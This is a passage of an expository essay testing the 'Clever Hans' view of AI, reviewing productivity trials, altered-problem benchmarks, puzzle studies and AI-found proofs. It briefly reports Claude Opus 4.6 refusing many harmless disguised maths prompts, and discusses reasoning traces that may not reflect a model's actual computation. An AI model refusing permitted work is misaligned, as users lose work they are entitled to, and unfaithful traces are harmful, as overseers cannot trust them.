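Stechly and colleagues measured the effect by giving GPT-4 100 puzzles of each of three kinds, all with solutions that a program can check. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. In graph coloring, the player colors the points of a network so that no two connected points have the same color. In Blocksworld, the player plans a series of moves to rearrange stacked blocks.

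| Puzzle | One attempt | Up to 15 attempts, program checks | Up to 25 attempts, program checks | Most common of 15 answers | GPT-4 checks its own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 28% | 42% | 6% | 3% |
| Graph coloring | 16% | 40% | 44% | 14% | 2% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 68% | 72% | 42% | 55% |

Reliable checking raised the scores a lot, while taking the most common answer hardly changed them. GPT-4 rejected nearly all of its own correct graph colorings. Telling it what was wrong with each attempt worked no better in graph coloring than asking the same question again, but raised the Blocksworld score to 87%.

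The gains were much smaller than the simple formula predicts. If GPT-4 had a 5% chance of solving any Game of 24 puzzle on each attempt, it would have solved 54% of them in 15 attempts instead of 28%. If its chance had likewise been the same on every Blocksworld problem, it would have solved nearly all of them. Evidently GPT-4 could solve some puzzles fairly often and others hardly ever, and a checker cannot select a correct answer that the model never gives. A model that is right one time in five on average can therefore reach at most the 67% in the example above. GPT-4's scores are long out of date, but this limit applies to newer models too.

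### When the user cannot check

Most users fall somewhere between perfect judgment and none. Suppose a user accepts 90% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones, and stops at the first answer that seems acceptable. If the model is right one time in five, the probability that the accepted answer is right is

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.69

The user might instead accept 65% of the wrong answers, as the hurried readers in Wen and colleagues' experiment did after the model was trained on human ratings. The probability that an accepted answer is right then falls to 0.26, hardly better than always taking the first answer. This user accepts the first answer 70% of the time and may still feel as sure of it as a careful checker would.

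The steering theory also has trouble with users who don't know the answer. Von Osten had to know a number to guide Hans to it. A user who neither knows the right answer nor could recognize it can't guide a chatbot to it either. So steering and selection can explain a chatbot's success only when someone in the conversation could tell a right answer from a wrong one.

In an experiment led by Aalto University in Finland, most users did little to guide ChatGPT. According to HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* (2025), about 500 people worked on logic problems from the American law school admission test, half of them with ChatGPT. The ChatGPT users rarely wrote more than one prompt per problem, and often they copied the question in and accepted the answer without checking it. They still did better than people do without ChatGPT.

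They also overestimated how well they had done, even though the researchers had promised extra pay for accurate estimates. Without AI, people often rate themselves a little too highly, and the least able usually do so the most. Among people using ChatGPT, the least able no longer overestimated the most, and those who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI were more overconfident. ChatGPT did help these users, but their opinion of the results was a poor guide to how much.

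### Finding out by trying

Bjarnason argued in 2025 that individuals cannot assess chatbots by experimenting on themselves, because the tools set off too many biases and their results vary too much. He doesn't think people can rely on research either. He calls studies of software and productivity extremely poor and mostly marketing, and says that few people in the industry have the training to judge them. He expects every institution, including universities, to be biased because so much money and prestige now depend on AI. Since outsiders can't tell how far this bias has affected a particular study, he assumes that it affects all of them. He adds that people who only half understand the technology rely on the judgment of colleagues and bosses who are biased too. He calls the result a "homeopathic superstition" that convinces a whole community it is becoming faster and smarter.

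Researchers can test his point about self-experiment. His distrust of research is harder to apply. If the money pushes studies toward favorable results, an unfavorable result deserves extra weight, but a favorable one may still be true. His comparison with homeopathy also weakens his case for distrusting research. Patients' satisfaction could never have settled whether homeopathic remedies work. Researchers found that they don't by comparing them with placebos in randomized trials, and researchers can run randomized trials of AI tools too.

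### Timing programmers

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, ran such a trial in the first half of 2025 (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). Sixteen programmers completed 246 tasks on established projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

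For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the average results were equivalent to these times with it:

- 76 minutes, as the programmers predicted beforehand
- 80 minutes, as they estimated after the study
- 119 minutes, as the researchers measured

The measured slowdown was uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The programmers' misjudgment is more striking. After months of work with the tools, they believed AI had reduced the time they needed by a fifth, when it had increased it by about that much. METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust lesson than "AI slows down developers".

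Von Osten saw Hans answer under both of his conditions, but a programmer does each task only once and has to compare the time it took with the time they imagine it would have taken under the other condition. The trial is therefore good support for the evidential claim, though not complete, because average times don't show whether the programmers could tell which tasks AI had helped with more. The trial has little bearing on the strong claim, because even an able new colleague can slow down someone who has known a project for five years.

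Google had already found the opposite effect with the same method. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 of the company's engineers a complex task. Those with AI features finished in about 21% less time, again with a wide margin of error. The tools dated from the summer of 2024, so they were older than those in METR's trial. The results probably differ because Google's engineers all did a task that the researchers had set, whereas METR's programmers chose tasks from projects they knew very well.

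METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning programmers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero, ranging from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning programmers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit. Many programmers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it. Another completed none of the tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI. The pay had also dropped from $150 an hour to $50, so programmers gave up less money by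 refusing, and people who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

These refusals show how much programmers had come to value the tools, but the first trial had shown how wrong programmers' impressions of them can be. The later trial may have missed the tasks on which AI helped most, as METR supposes, but the missing tasks matter less if the programmers misjudged where AI helped. METR thinks AI probably sped programmers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much.

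METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked in three different ways how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Respondents can sincerely report both, because a researcher may use AI to build an interactive chart that would once have taken days and would not have been worth the time.

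METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. Seven people gave at least two answers of tenfold or more. METR was able to examine published work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the medians may not reflect even what technical workers believe.

### Counting finished work

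*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used records of finished work, which do not depend on anyone's memory of how long it took. It studied a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineers' output within a year. The researchers measured output by the number of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before accepting. They had records of 196,212 pull requests by 802 programmers from January 2024 to April 2026, and logs of when each programmer used AI. They compared each programmer's output before and after the programmer started using AI, and adjusted for changes in output among colleagues whose use stayed the same.

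Programmers' output rose by about 12% when they first used AI, kept growing with further use, and had nearly doubled in the tenth month. Working more days explained at most a fifth of the increase. The added changes were also larger, so the programmers were not just splitting their work into smaller pieces. Gains were greatest in newer code and barely present in the oldest, which may help explain why METR's programmers, who worked on mature projects, did so badly in 2025. The estimate was 1.5 times instead of double under the strictest adjustment for changes that affected everyone in the same month.

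Because the programmers chose when and how much to use AI, He and colleagues are not confident of exactly how much it raised output, though they are confident that it did. They also consider the company an unusually favorable case because it did not limit spending on AI tools.

A pull request counts as finished work only after somebody accepts it, and the review process changed. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. Automated review soon covered more of them than human review did, and the remaining human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The count of accepted pull requests would exaggerate the gain if reviewers were approving bad code. However, neither the share of changes that programmers later reversed nor the number of later fixes rose, which is some evidence that they weren't.

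*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a larger study, also measured how many programs people released. It used data on more than 100,000 people and matched programmers who adopted AI tools with similar ones from a year earlier. With all the tools combined, saved code changes rose by 180%, the number of projects people worked on by 50%, and releases by 30%. The number of new apps in four large app stores also rose, but total use of new apps did not.

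Demirer and colleagues explain this by the human work that remains. Someone has to review the code, decide what to release and get it out. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and this human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. As a simplified case, let C be the amount of code and H the human effort, and give them equal weight. Output is then

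Y = (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If C and H both start at 1, Y is 1. Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises Y to 1.21, and even unlimited code raises it only to 1.26.

A programmer who watches a model write code sees the stage with the largest gain, and may easily overestimate the effect on the final product. But a 30% increase in releases is still substantial, and users' generous reading of the output doesn't explain it. Use of new apps stayed flat, which is harder to interpret because Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether the apps are bad or whether good apps need time to find an audience.

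*Who is using AI to code?* (2026) covers more than 30 million code changes by about 160,000 programmers and estimates that AI raised their quarterly output by a much smaller amount, 3.6%. The studies differ in their tools, dates and measures, so their results can't be combined into one number. They found a loss, gains too small to be sure of, and large gains, and the programmers' own reports of how much AI had helped could not have shown which was which. This supports the evidential claim, but it also counts against the idea that the benefits are imaginary, because the methods that exposed the programmers' mistake in 2025 have found real gains elsewhere.

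### Removing the user

None of these studies fully separates the model's contribution from the user's. A programmer who finishes sooner with AI has still chosen the task, written the prompts, rejected some of the code and fixed the rest. Output at the company He and colleagues studied grew with practice, which may partly reflect people getting better at these steps. A critic can therefore accept every measured gain and still attribute the intelligence to the programmer.

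Pfungst's test was to give the horse Hans problems to which nobody present knew the answer. If Hans solved them, Pfungst wrote, "the examination would be closed" and von Osten would be justified in everything he claimed.

The equivalent test for a language model uses a problem that nobody involved can solve, with a prompt written in advance and no human messages after that. A program accepts or rejects the answers, and the researchers report every attempt, since reporting only the successes would hide a selection effect. People still choose the problem and write the checking program, but a program that only accepts or rejects answers cannot lead a model to a long solution, for the same reason that a user who only says "no" cannot.

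Critics of the models were among the first to insist on testing them without human help. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) used automatic checking to keep subjective judgment out of the results, and found that the models of the time could not plan on their own even in a simple everyday domain. Developers now let models work alone for hours or days. Anyone who counted the 2023 failures against the models has to count success without human help in their favor.

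## What do failures and misleading reasoning traces show?

Automatic checking has exposed strange failures as well as successes. A model may solve a word problem, then get it wrong when someone adds a remark that has no bearing on the answer. Many critics draw a conclusion about the original success:

1. Anyone who understands a problem can still solve it after a change that does not affect the solution.
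2. The model solves the problem but fails after such a change.
3. So the model did not solve the original problem by understanding it.

The first premise is too strong even when applied to people. Many people who know the story of Noah will answer "two" when someone asks how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. They understand the story but overlook the name. The argument therefore needs common failures that people with understanding would rarely make. Several research groups have looked for such failures.

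### Altered word problems

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) tested 25 models on altered school arithmetic problems. The researchers, most of them at Apple, started from GSM8K, a popular set of more than 8,000 word problems. Developers may have accidentally trained models on some of these problems, so a high score could partly reflect memory. The researchers turned 100 of the problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, then filled in each template 50 times. They made some versions harder by adding conditions, and in others they inserted a remark that looked relevant but did not affect the answer.

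In one of these, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. Five of Sunday's kiwis are slightly small. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

The table gives the percentage of right answers for four of the models.

| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant remark |
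|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

The drop in accuracy from changing names and numbers is the least secure result. Critics argued that the researchers had used the wrong statistical test, and Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that the drop is not statistically significant under the critics' assumptions. Adding irrelevant remarks lowered accuracy far more. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same problem without the remark did not generally help, though some weaker models improved a lot.

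Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models match patterns from their training data and do not reason. In school problems, a phrase like "but five of them were" often does signal a subtraction. But these problems also seldom include irrelevant facts, so a solver might reasonably assume that the small kiwis affect the answer. It is harder to excuse o1-preview's mistake on a problem that listed the current prices of some school supplies, asked what Liam should pay now, and mentioned that prices had been 10% lower last year. The model took off the 10% and answered $261.90 instead of $291.

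The researchers write that they would not expect a schoolchild with real understanding to vary as much as the models did. That is plausible, but a fair comparison would need schoolchildren's scores on the same altered problems.

These models are long out of date. Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, tested newer ones on problems from AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition. They disguised each problem in 13 ways without changing its numbers, logic or answer. One disguise spelled every word backwards, another alternated the words of two different problems, and a third put "not not" in front of adjectives and numbers. Every prompt explained how to undo the disguise. The accuracy of the open models, whose weights anyone can download, fell by up to 54% when averaged across the disguises, and by up to 100% on some of them. GPT-5.4 and Gemini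 3.1 Pro largely withstood the disguises. Claude Opus 4.6 refused many of the prompts, which lowered its score, so the score is a poor measure of its mathematical ability.

Recognizing a disguised problem is a different task from ignoring irrelevant details, so the best models of 2026 may still make the kiwi mistake. But critics can no longer assume that superficial changes sharply reduce every model's performance.

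### Apple's puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same Apple researchers, tested reasoning models, which are language models trained to write a long reasoning trace before answering. The study gave them four kinds of puzzle that can be made gradually larger without changing the rules, and a simulator checked every move.

One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N disks takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. Another was River Crossing, in which actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be near another actor's agent unless the first actor's own agent is there too. The other two involved jumping checkers and stacked blocks.

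On the smallest puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models were ahead on medium-sized puzzles, and beyond a certain size both kinds failed completely. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models wrote shorter traces, although they had plenty of room to write more. Putting the solution method in the prompt did not help, which surprised the researchers because following a method should be easier than finding one.

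The models' performance also varied between puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made around 100 correct moves in a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi but went wrong after about four moves of a River Crossing puzzle that takes only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the web contains few examples of the larger River Crossing puzzles, so the model may not have seen many in training.

Lawsen (2025) blamed the models' failures on the design of the tests in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that Lawsen says Claude Opus mostly wrote. The researchers had counted models as failing River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution. The longest tower solutions would not fit within the models' output limits, and one model had stopped early with a remark about not making the answer too long. When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print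 the solution for 15 disks, they usually wrote a correct one, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

Shojaee and colleagues accepted part of this. Their revised paper leaves out towers of more than 12 disks and crossings with six or more pairs. The main result still holds, because the models began to fail at seven or eight disks and at three pairs. Lawsen also concedes that the failures came well before the output limit, but suggests that the models cut their answers short anyway. Stopping early can't explain an illegal move about 40 moves into a 255-move solution.

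Small slips might explain the collapse in accuracy. Suppose a solver knows the method but makes an unnoticed mistake on 1% of moves. Its chance of completing M moves perfectly is 0.99ᴹ, which is 73% for five disks, 8% for eight and about 0.003% for ten. Plotted against the number of disks, accuracy would seem to collapse suddenly, even though the error rate per move stays the same. With many disks, the first mistake would also usually come long before the last move. But a constant slip rate doesn't explain the shorter traces or the early errors in River Crossing.

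Shojaee and colleagues point out that standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data. They compare accepting a program instead of a list of moves with letting a student use software to do the integrals in an exam. The comparison is reasonable if the model has only recalled the program. But a person who writes ten lines of code instead of listing 32,767 moves has not shown a lack of understanding.

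In July 2026, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI called Apple's results "wrong" in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* and attributed them to a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete. He said his company's models "starting with GPT-5.5 do not suffer from this issue", and added that it would be interesting to revisit the results. Nobody appears to have published a rerun of all four puzzles on models that recent.

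Two related studies give him partial support. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro did well on Blocksworld, the stacked-blocks puzzle, even when the researchers disguised it. Its traces grew in proportion to the length of the plan, whereas the traces in Apple's study shrank as the puzzles became too hard.

Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) had a less favorable result in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*. Their task uses a hidden formula of many terms, each of which comes out as 0 or 1. The formula outputs 1 if an odd number of terms are 1, and 0 otherwise. The model sees the terms found so far and a batch of examples, and must identify the next term. For each example, it must calculate what the known terms contribute, cancel that contribution, and work out which term would explain what remains. For instance,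 if the output is 1 and exactly one known term is 1, the next term must be 0.

As the number of known terms grew, accuracy collapsed, even for recent models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. Letting the models write and run code largely prevented this. The failures without code contradict Bubeck if he meant that new models no longer break down on long, exact calculations, but he may have meant only Apple's puzzles. Few people could do such a calculation reliably without a computer, so failing at it is weak evidence that a solver doesn't understand the task.

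### Potemkin understanding

Long puzzles test a model's ability to keep working through many steps as well as its understanding. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues avoided this problem in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) by asking models to define a concept and then use it in a short task.

GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. Mancoridis and colleagues then gave it a four-line poem with the last word of the third line missing. The first line ended in "out", the second in "frost" and the fourth in "lost". The missing word had to rhyme with "out", so "about" would have worked, but GPT-4o supplied "soft". When the researchers asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it correctly said no. "Soft" does sound a little like "frost" and "lost", so GPT-4o may have matched the wrong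 lines.

A teacher would find this combination of answers baffling. Exams for people rely on people misunderstanding things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will both define and write haiku incorrectly. A few well-chosen questions can therefore show whether a person understands.

Mancoridis and colleagues call such a set of questions a keystone. It is a small set of questions about a concept such that any person who answers them all correctly would also answer every other question about the concept correctly. A system has potemkin understanding if it answers every keystone question correctly but gets other questions about the concept wrong. The name refers to the sham villages supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. If models can misunderstand in ways that people do not, passing a keystone designed for people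 is much weaker evidence that a model understands the concept.

The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model had given a correct definition, it then

- misjudged whether something was an example of the concept about 27% of the time, where guessing would give 50%
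- failed to produce a suitable example 40% of the time
- failed to edit an example as instructed 40% of the time.

In another test, each model produced an example or a non-example of a concept, then judged in a separate conversation whether it was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 about 2%. Mancoridis and colleagues take these contradictions to show that the models hold conflicting ideas of a concept. Conflicting ideas don't explain DeepSeek-R1's failures well, because it rarely contradicted itself but still failed 52% of the editing tasks.

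The argument's main weakness is its assumption that people who can define a concept can also apply it. Students often recite definitions they can't apply, and the researchers themselves mention a student who knows the quadratic formula but has never used it. They reply that models that had to use a concept correctly in some cases, as well as define it, were only modestly more likely to succeed later. They also give examples of mistakes that they think no person who understood the concept would make. Testing people on the same tasks would be better evidence.

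The gap between knowing and applying persists in newer models, though its size varies. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026), three versions of GPT-5.6 recognized 97% to 98% of revisions to medical knowledge but fully applied only 76% to 78%. The open models in the study fully applied 51% to 68%. Doctors can also know about a new guideline and still follow the old one.

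*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) reports a more extreme case. On one set of stories, a Llama model identified what a character knew or believed 99.4% of the time, but used this correctly to predict or judge behavior only 27.5% of the time. The gap was small on a second set. On part of a third, a Qwen model did better at applying the information than at identifying it. The researchers also recovered some of the lost performance by changing how they used the models, which suggests that the models already had part of the ability.

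A model's knowledge can cause it to make mistakes. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) asked models to judge definitions that the researchers had deliberately made incorrect. The definition of demand paging, in which a computer loads parts of a program into memory when they are needed, lacked an essential element. Claude Opus 4.6 supplied that element in its reasoning trace and rated the definition correct. In 78 cases, both reasoning models in the study accepted an incorrect definition that at least one simpler model rejected.

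Harold Garfinkel's students made a similar mistake when they interpreted random answers as sensible advice. Here the model was the overly generous reader. It failed to read what was in front of it, but it did so because it had the correct definition available.

### Shortcuts and jagged ability

A correct answer can also come from a poor method. Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, describes a 2018 example in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*. A neural network classified photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant with high accuracy. But the photographs of malignant lesions more often included a ruler, and the network was more likely to classify a lesion as malignant if there was a ruler in the photograph.

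Mitchell and her colleagues found something similar in reasoning models. According to Quanta Magazine, the models did extremely well on carefully designed visual analogy puzzles, but by using "surface-level 'shortcuts'". Suppose the largest shape survives in every example of a puzzle, and is also always red. A solver who keeps the red shape will be right as long as the largest shape is red, but wrong when it is blue. High scores on such puzzles would therefore overstate how well a model had grasped the idea the puzzles were meant to test.

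A shortcut is still something the network found in the photographs. The ruler was associated with malignant lesions, and the network would have used it whether or not anyone read its answers. Discovering the shortcut should make a hospital trust the network less with photographs taken elsewhere, but it gives no reason to think that the doctors imagined the network's accuracy on the original ones.

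The resulting pattern, in which a system does very well on some problems and fails on others that look similar, is often called "jagged intelligence". Mitchell notes that one skill often predicts related skills in people but not in AI systems. In *BrainBench* (2026), a set of trick questions that require common sense, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly answered every question about misleading quantities but only 73% of those with an unstated physical constraint. On questions about negations and exceptions, GPT-5.4 with extended thinking scored lowest of the models tested, at 47%, and the much smaller and older GPT-4o mini scored highest, at 73%.

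Users who expect a model's skills to go together as a person's do can therefore misjudge it in either direction.

### Reading a trace as thinking

Users of reasoning models often see text that reads like someone thinking aloud, with remarks such as "wait" or "let me check". Quanta Magazine describes several experiments that cast doubt on this resemblance.

In 2025, Subbarao Kambhampati's group trained a model on incorrect or irrelevant reasoning traces instead of correct ones, and it did no worse on a formal reasoning task. A model trained only on correct traces sometimes produced an invalid trace followed by a correct solution. In 2024, researchers at New York University found that strings of dots could work in place of a readable trace. One of them, William Merrill, concludes that there is "no guarantee the chain of thought has to be meaningful in any sense".

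Dots may help because a language model runs its whole network again for every token it processes, so a longer text gives it more opportunity to calculate, even if the text is meaningless. The experiment shows that a model can do useful computation without producing a sensible trace, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku got from Dallas to Austin through an internal step about Texas that it never wrote down. The result is also difficult for the illusion theory to explain, because the answers improved even though a generous reader could hardly find a line of reasoning in a row of dots, as they can in a paragraph of English.

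Another 2025 study, from Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, found that between 30% and 60% of the steps in open reasoning models had "minimal causal impact" on answers to mathematics questions. Removing half of the steps barely reduced performance. Many steps in a person's rough work are also unnecessary, especially if the person already knows the answer and is checking it.

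That may be true of models too. *The Detection-Extraction Gap* (2026) tested how early in a trace the final answer could be recovered. In a check on 50 problems, answers recovered from the first 2% of the trace matched the final answer 90% of the time. The researchers warn that this does not show the model had settled on the answer by then, because it may only have been able to reach it from that point. Their problems did not include competition mathematics. In Apple's puzzles, the right solution tended to appear early in the trace for easy puzzles and late for moderately hard ones. The later steps of a trace may therefore matter more on harder problems.

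The way developers train reasoning models gives little reason to expect accurate traces. If a program rewards a model only for a correct final answer, an invalid trace that reaches it earns the same reward as a valid one. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that he doubts such training encourages models to report their reasoning faithfully.

Users often don't see the original trace, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic keep the raw traces of their reasoning models private. When OpenAI announced that a model had solved a well-known geometry problem in 2026, Bubeck said that the company had released the chain of thought for anyone to look at. According to Quanta Magazine, the released text was a summary that two human experts had rewritten with another OpenAI model. Some of the clarity of such a text comes from the editing.

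The illusion theory is more plausible when it comes to misleading reasoning traces. A user who reads "let me check" and believes that the model has checked something may be imagining a process that never took place. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues argue in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (November 2026) that this leads people to defer to AI systems, though they report no experiment of their own. They reason that a trace makes the system look like a thinker, and that people can defer only to something they regard as capable of judging. But they don't claim that looking like a thinker is enough, since nobody trusts every human being to calculate a dose of medicine. People defer when they also believe that the system knows more than they do.

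Lack and colleagues recommend discouraging people from asking models to explain their answers. They cite research in which explanations increased trust even though their content was random. Their argument also fits Mark Steyvers and colleagues' finding that longer explanations raised users' confidence without improving their judgment. A direct test would show people the same answers with and without reasoning traces and measure how often they accepted the wrong ones. Lack and colleagues assume that language models reproduce patterns without understanding, so their paper is not evidence for that view.

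### Wishful mnemonics

The words people use for these systems may encourage the mistake. In 1976, the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about colleagues who gave parts of their programs names such as "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL", which he called wishful mnemonics. A programmer who does this has assumed what needs proving, and may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". McDermott advised programmers to call the main loop something like "G0034" instead, and then see whether they could convince anyone that G0034 implemented some part of understanding.

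"Reasoning model", "thinking tokens" and "chain of thought" are also good candidates for replacement with neutral names. If we call the trace G0034, we can still say that models usually solve more problems when they produce G0034 first, and that its length sometimes grows with the length of the solution. But we would need an experiment to support the claim that G0034 is the model's reasoning.

The same advice applies to unflattering names such as "parrot", "potemkin" and "illusion of thinking", which also suggest a conclusion about what happens inside a model. Apple's "The Illusion of Thinking" found that some models from early 2025 stopped solving certain puzzles above a certain size, and wrote less as the puzzles neared that size. The result is interesting, but under a neutral title readers would not take it to settle whether the models could think.

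### Where the failures point

Failures can reveal where correct answers come from. Clever Hans failed when his questioner didn't know the answer, which showed that he depended on the questioner. In these studies, the failures were related to features of the problem. Models failed when a problem contained an irrelevant remark, required more steps, or asked them to use a concept instead of defining it. If users supplied the correct answers, accuracy should have depended on what the person asking knew, but the researchers had fixed these problems in advance.

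The same checks also identified both the successes and the failures. A critic who accepts that the simulator correctly marked Claude's eight-disk solutions wrong has no reason to doubt that it correctly marked the five-disk solutions right. The same is true of the arithmetic, where GPT-4o solved about 95% of problems with new names and numbers, but only 63% when irrelevant remarks were added. A method that often fails when such remarks are added is fragile, but the answer of 190 kiwis was correct without a reader having to interpret it generously.

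The failures support the evidential claim. Clear definitions and orderly traces would impress a user, but models can produce both without the abilities we would expect of a person who wrote them. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google whose laboratory got results similar to Apple's, wants systems that can "apply an algorithm reliably, regardless of whether you call [it] reasoning or not". Many of the models in these studies fell short of that standard. But even if Kambhampati is right that the models approximately retrieve solutions from their training data, the correct answers still come from the model and its data, and the reader plays no part in producing them.

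## Can an illusion in the user explain a solved problem?

The main objection to the illusion theory is that language models have solved problems to which no user knew the answer. In 2026, they settled mathematical questions that specialists had failed to answer for decades. Pfungst would have believed in Clever Hans if the horse had solved problems to which nobody present knew the answer. If users supplied everything that looks intelligent in a model's output, the output would fail every test that involves no interpretation, but some of it passes such tests.

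Lean, a widely used proof checker, checks each step of a proof as written, whereas a human referee may accept a step because the author wrote "clearly". A test suite likewise checks what a program actually returns, and decoding a long letter with the wrong key produces gibberish, whatever the reader hopes to find. When a model's work passes a test of this kind, its quality can't have come from whoever read it afterwards.

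People still have to interpret the formal statement of a theorem, for instance to confirm that certain lines of Lean express the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. But a reader who confirms this has added nothing to the proof, which Levent Alpöge obtained from Anthropic's models in November and which runs to 17.4 million lines. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, mentions that bugs in Lean have allowed proofs of 0 = 1. A proof that exploited such a bug would be worthless, but a program would have accepted it, so a user's illusion would not explain its success either. Aaronson adds that people have had to retract several AI results that lacked a Lean certificate, but none yet that had one.

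### Points at distance one

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. Points spaced evenly along a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős did better by rescaling the grid. Because 25 is both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4², a point well inside a grid of whole numbers has 12 others at distance 5: four along its row and column, and eight that lie three steps along one axis and four along the other. If we shrink the grid to a fifth of its size, all those distances become 1, and there are about 6n pairs. Replacing 25 with a number that is a sum of two squares in more ways gives even more pairs.

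The number of pairs then grows like n^(1 + C/log log n), where C is a constant. Since log log n increases without limit, the extra part of the exponent shrinks towards zero. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep it from shrinking, and most mathematicians agreed.

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model proved them wrong. For infinitely many values of n, it constructed arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The Princeton mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. According to OpenAI (2026), the model was general-purpose, neither trained specifically for mathematics nor aimed at this problem. The company was running it on a collection of Erdős's questions.

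The construction starts with a set of complex numbers u of length 1. Each point x can then be paired with x + u for every u in the set, so a larger set gives more pairs at distance 1. Erdős enlarged the set for his grid by using more primes within a single number system, the numbers a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model instead kept the primes fixed and used a sequence of ever larger number systems, in which those primes split into more and more factors.

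People contributed very little before the answer existed. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in a reader's comment under *OpenAI Model’s Proof of Erdős Unit Distance Problem* (2026), an AI system wrote the problem statement, the model produced the solution, and an automated grader, also an AI system, rated it as very likely correct. Mathematicians at the company started to examine the solution carefully only after that.

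The final check was human, however. When Quanta Magazine asked whether Lean had verified the result, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI replied that people don't use Lean when they reason. The readers who checked the proof had expected the opposite result, which makes it less likely that they were too generous, as a critic could suggest. Nine mathematicians also wrote a shorter and more general version of the proof in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). Sawin, for example, saw that primes above a single ordinary prime number were enough, where the model had used primes above several. It is hard to see how anyone could simplify and extend an argument they had only imagined.

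### Two theorems in November

In the late 2000s, Aaronson and Andris Ambainis published a conjecture to help determine whether a quantum computer could answer yes-or-no questions about a long random string of bits with far fewer reads than an ordinary computer needs. After T reads, the quantum computer's probability of saying yes is a polynomial in the bits, of degree at most 2T. They conjectured that if the value of such a polynomial varies appreciably, at least one bit appreciably affects it.

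PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) illustrates this with the polynomial

f(x) = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

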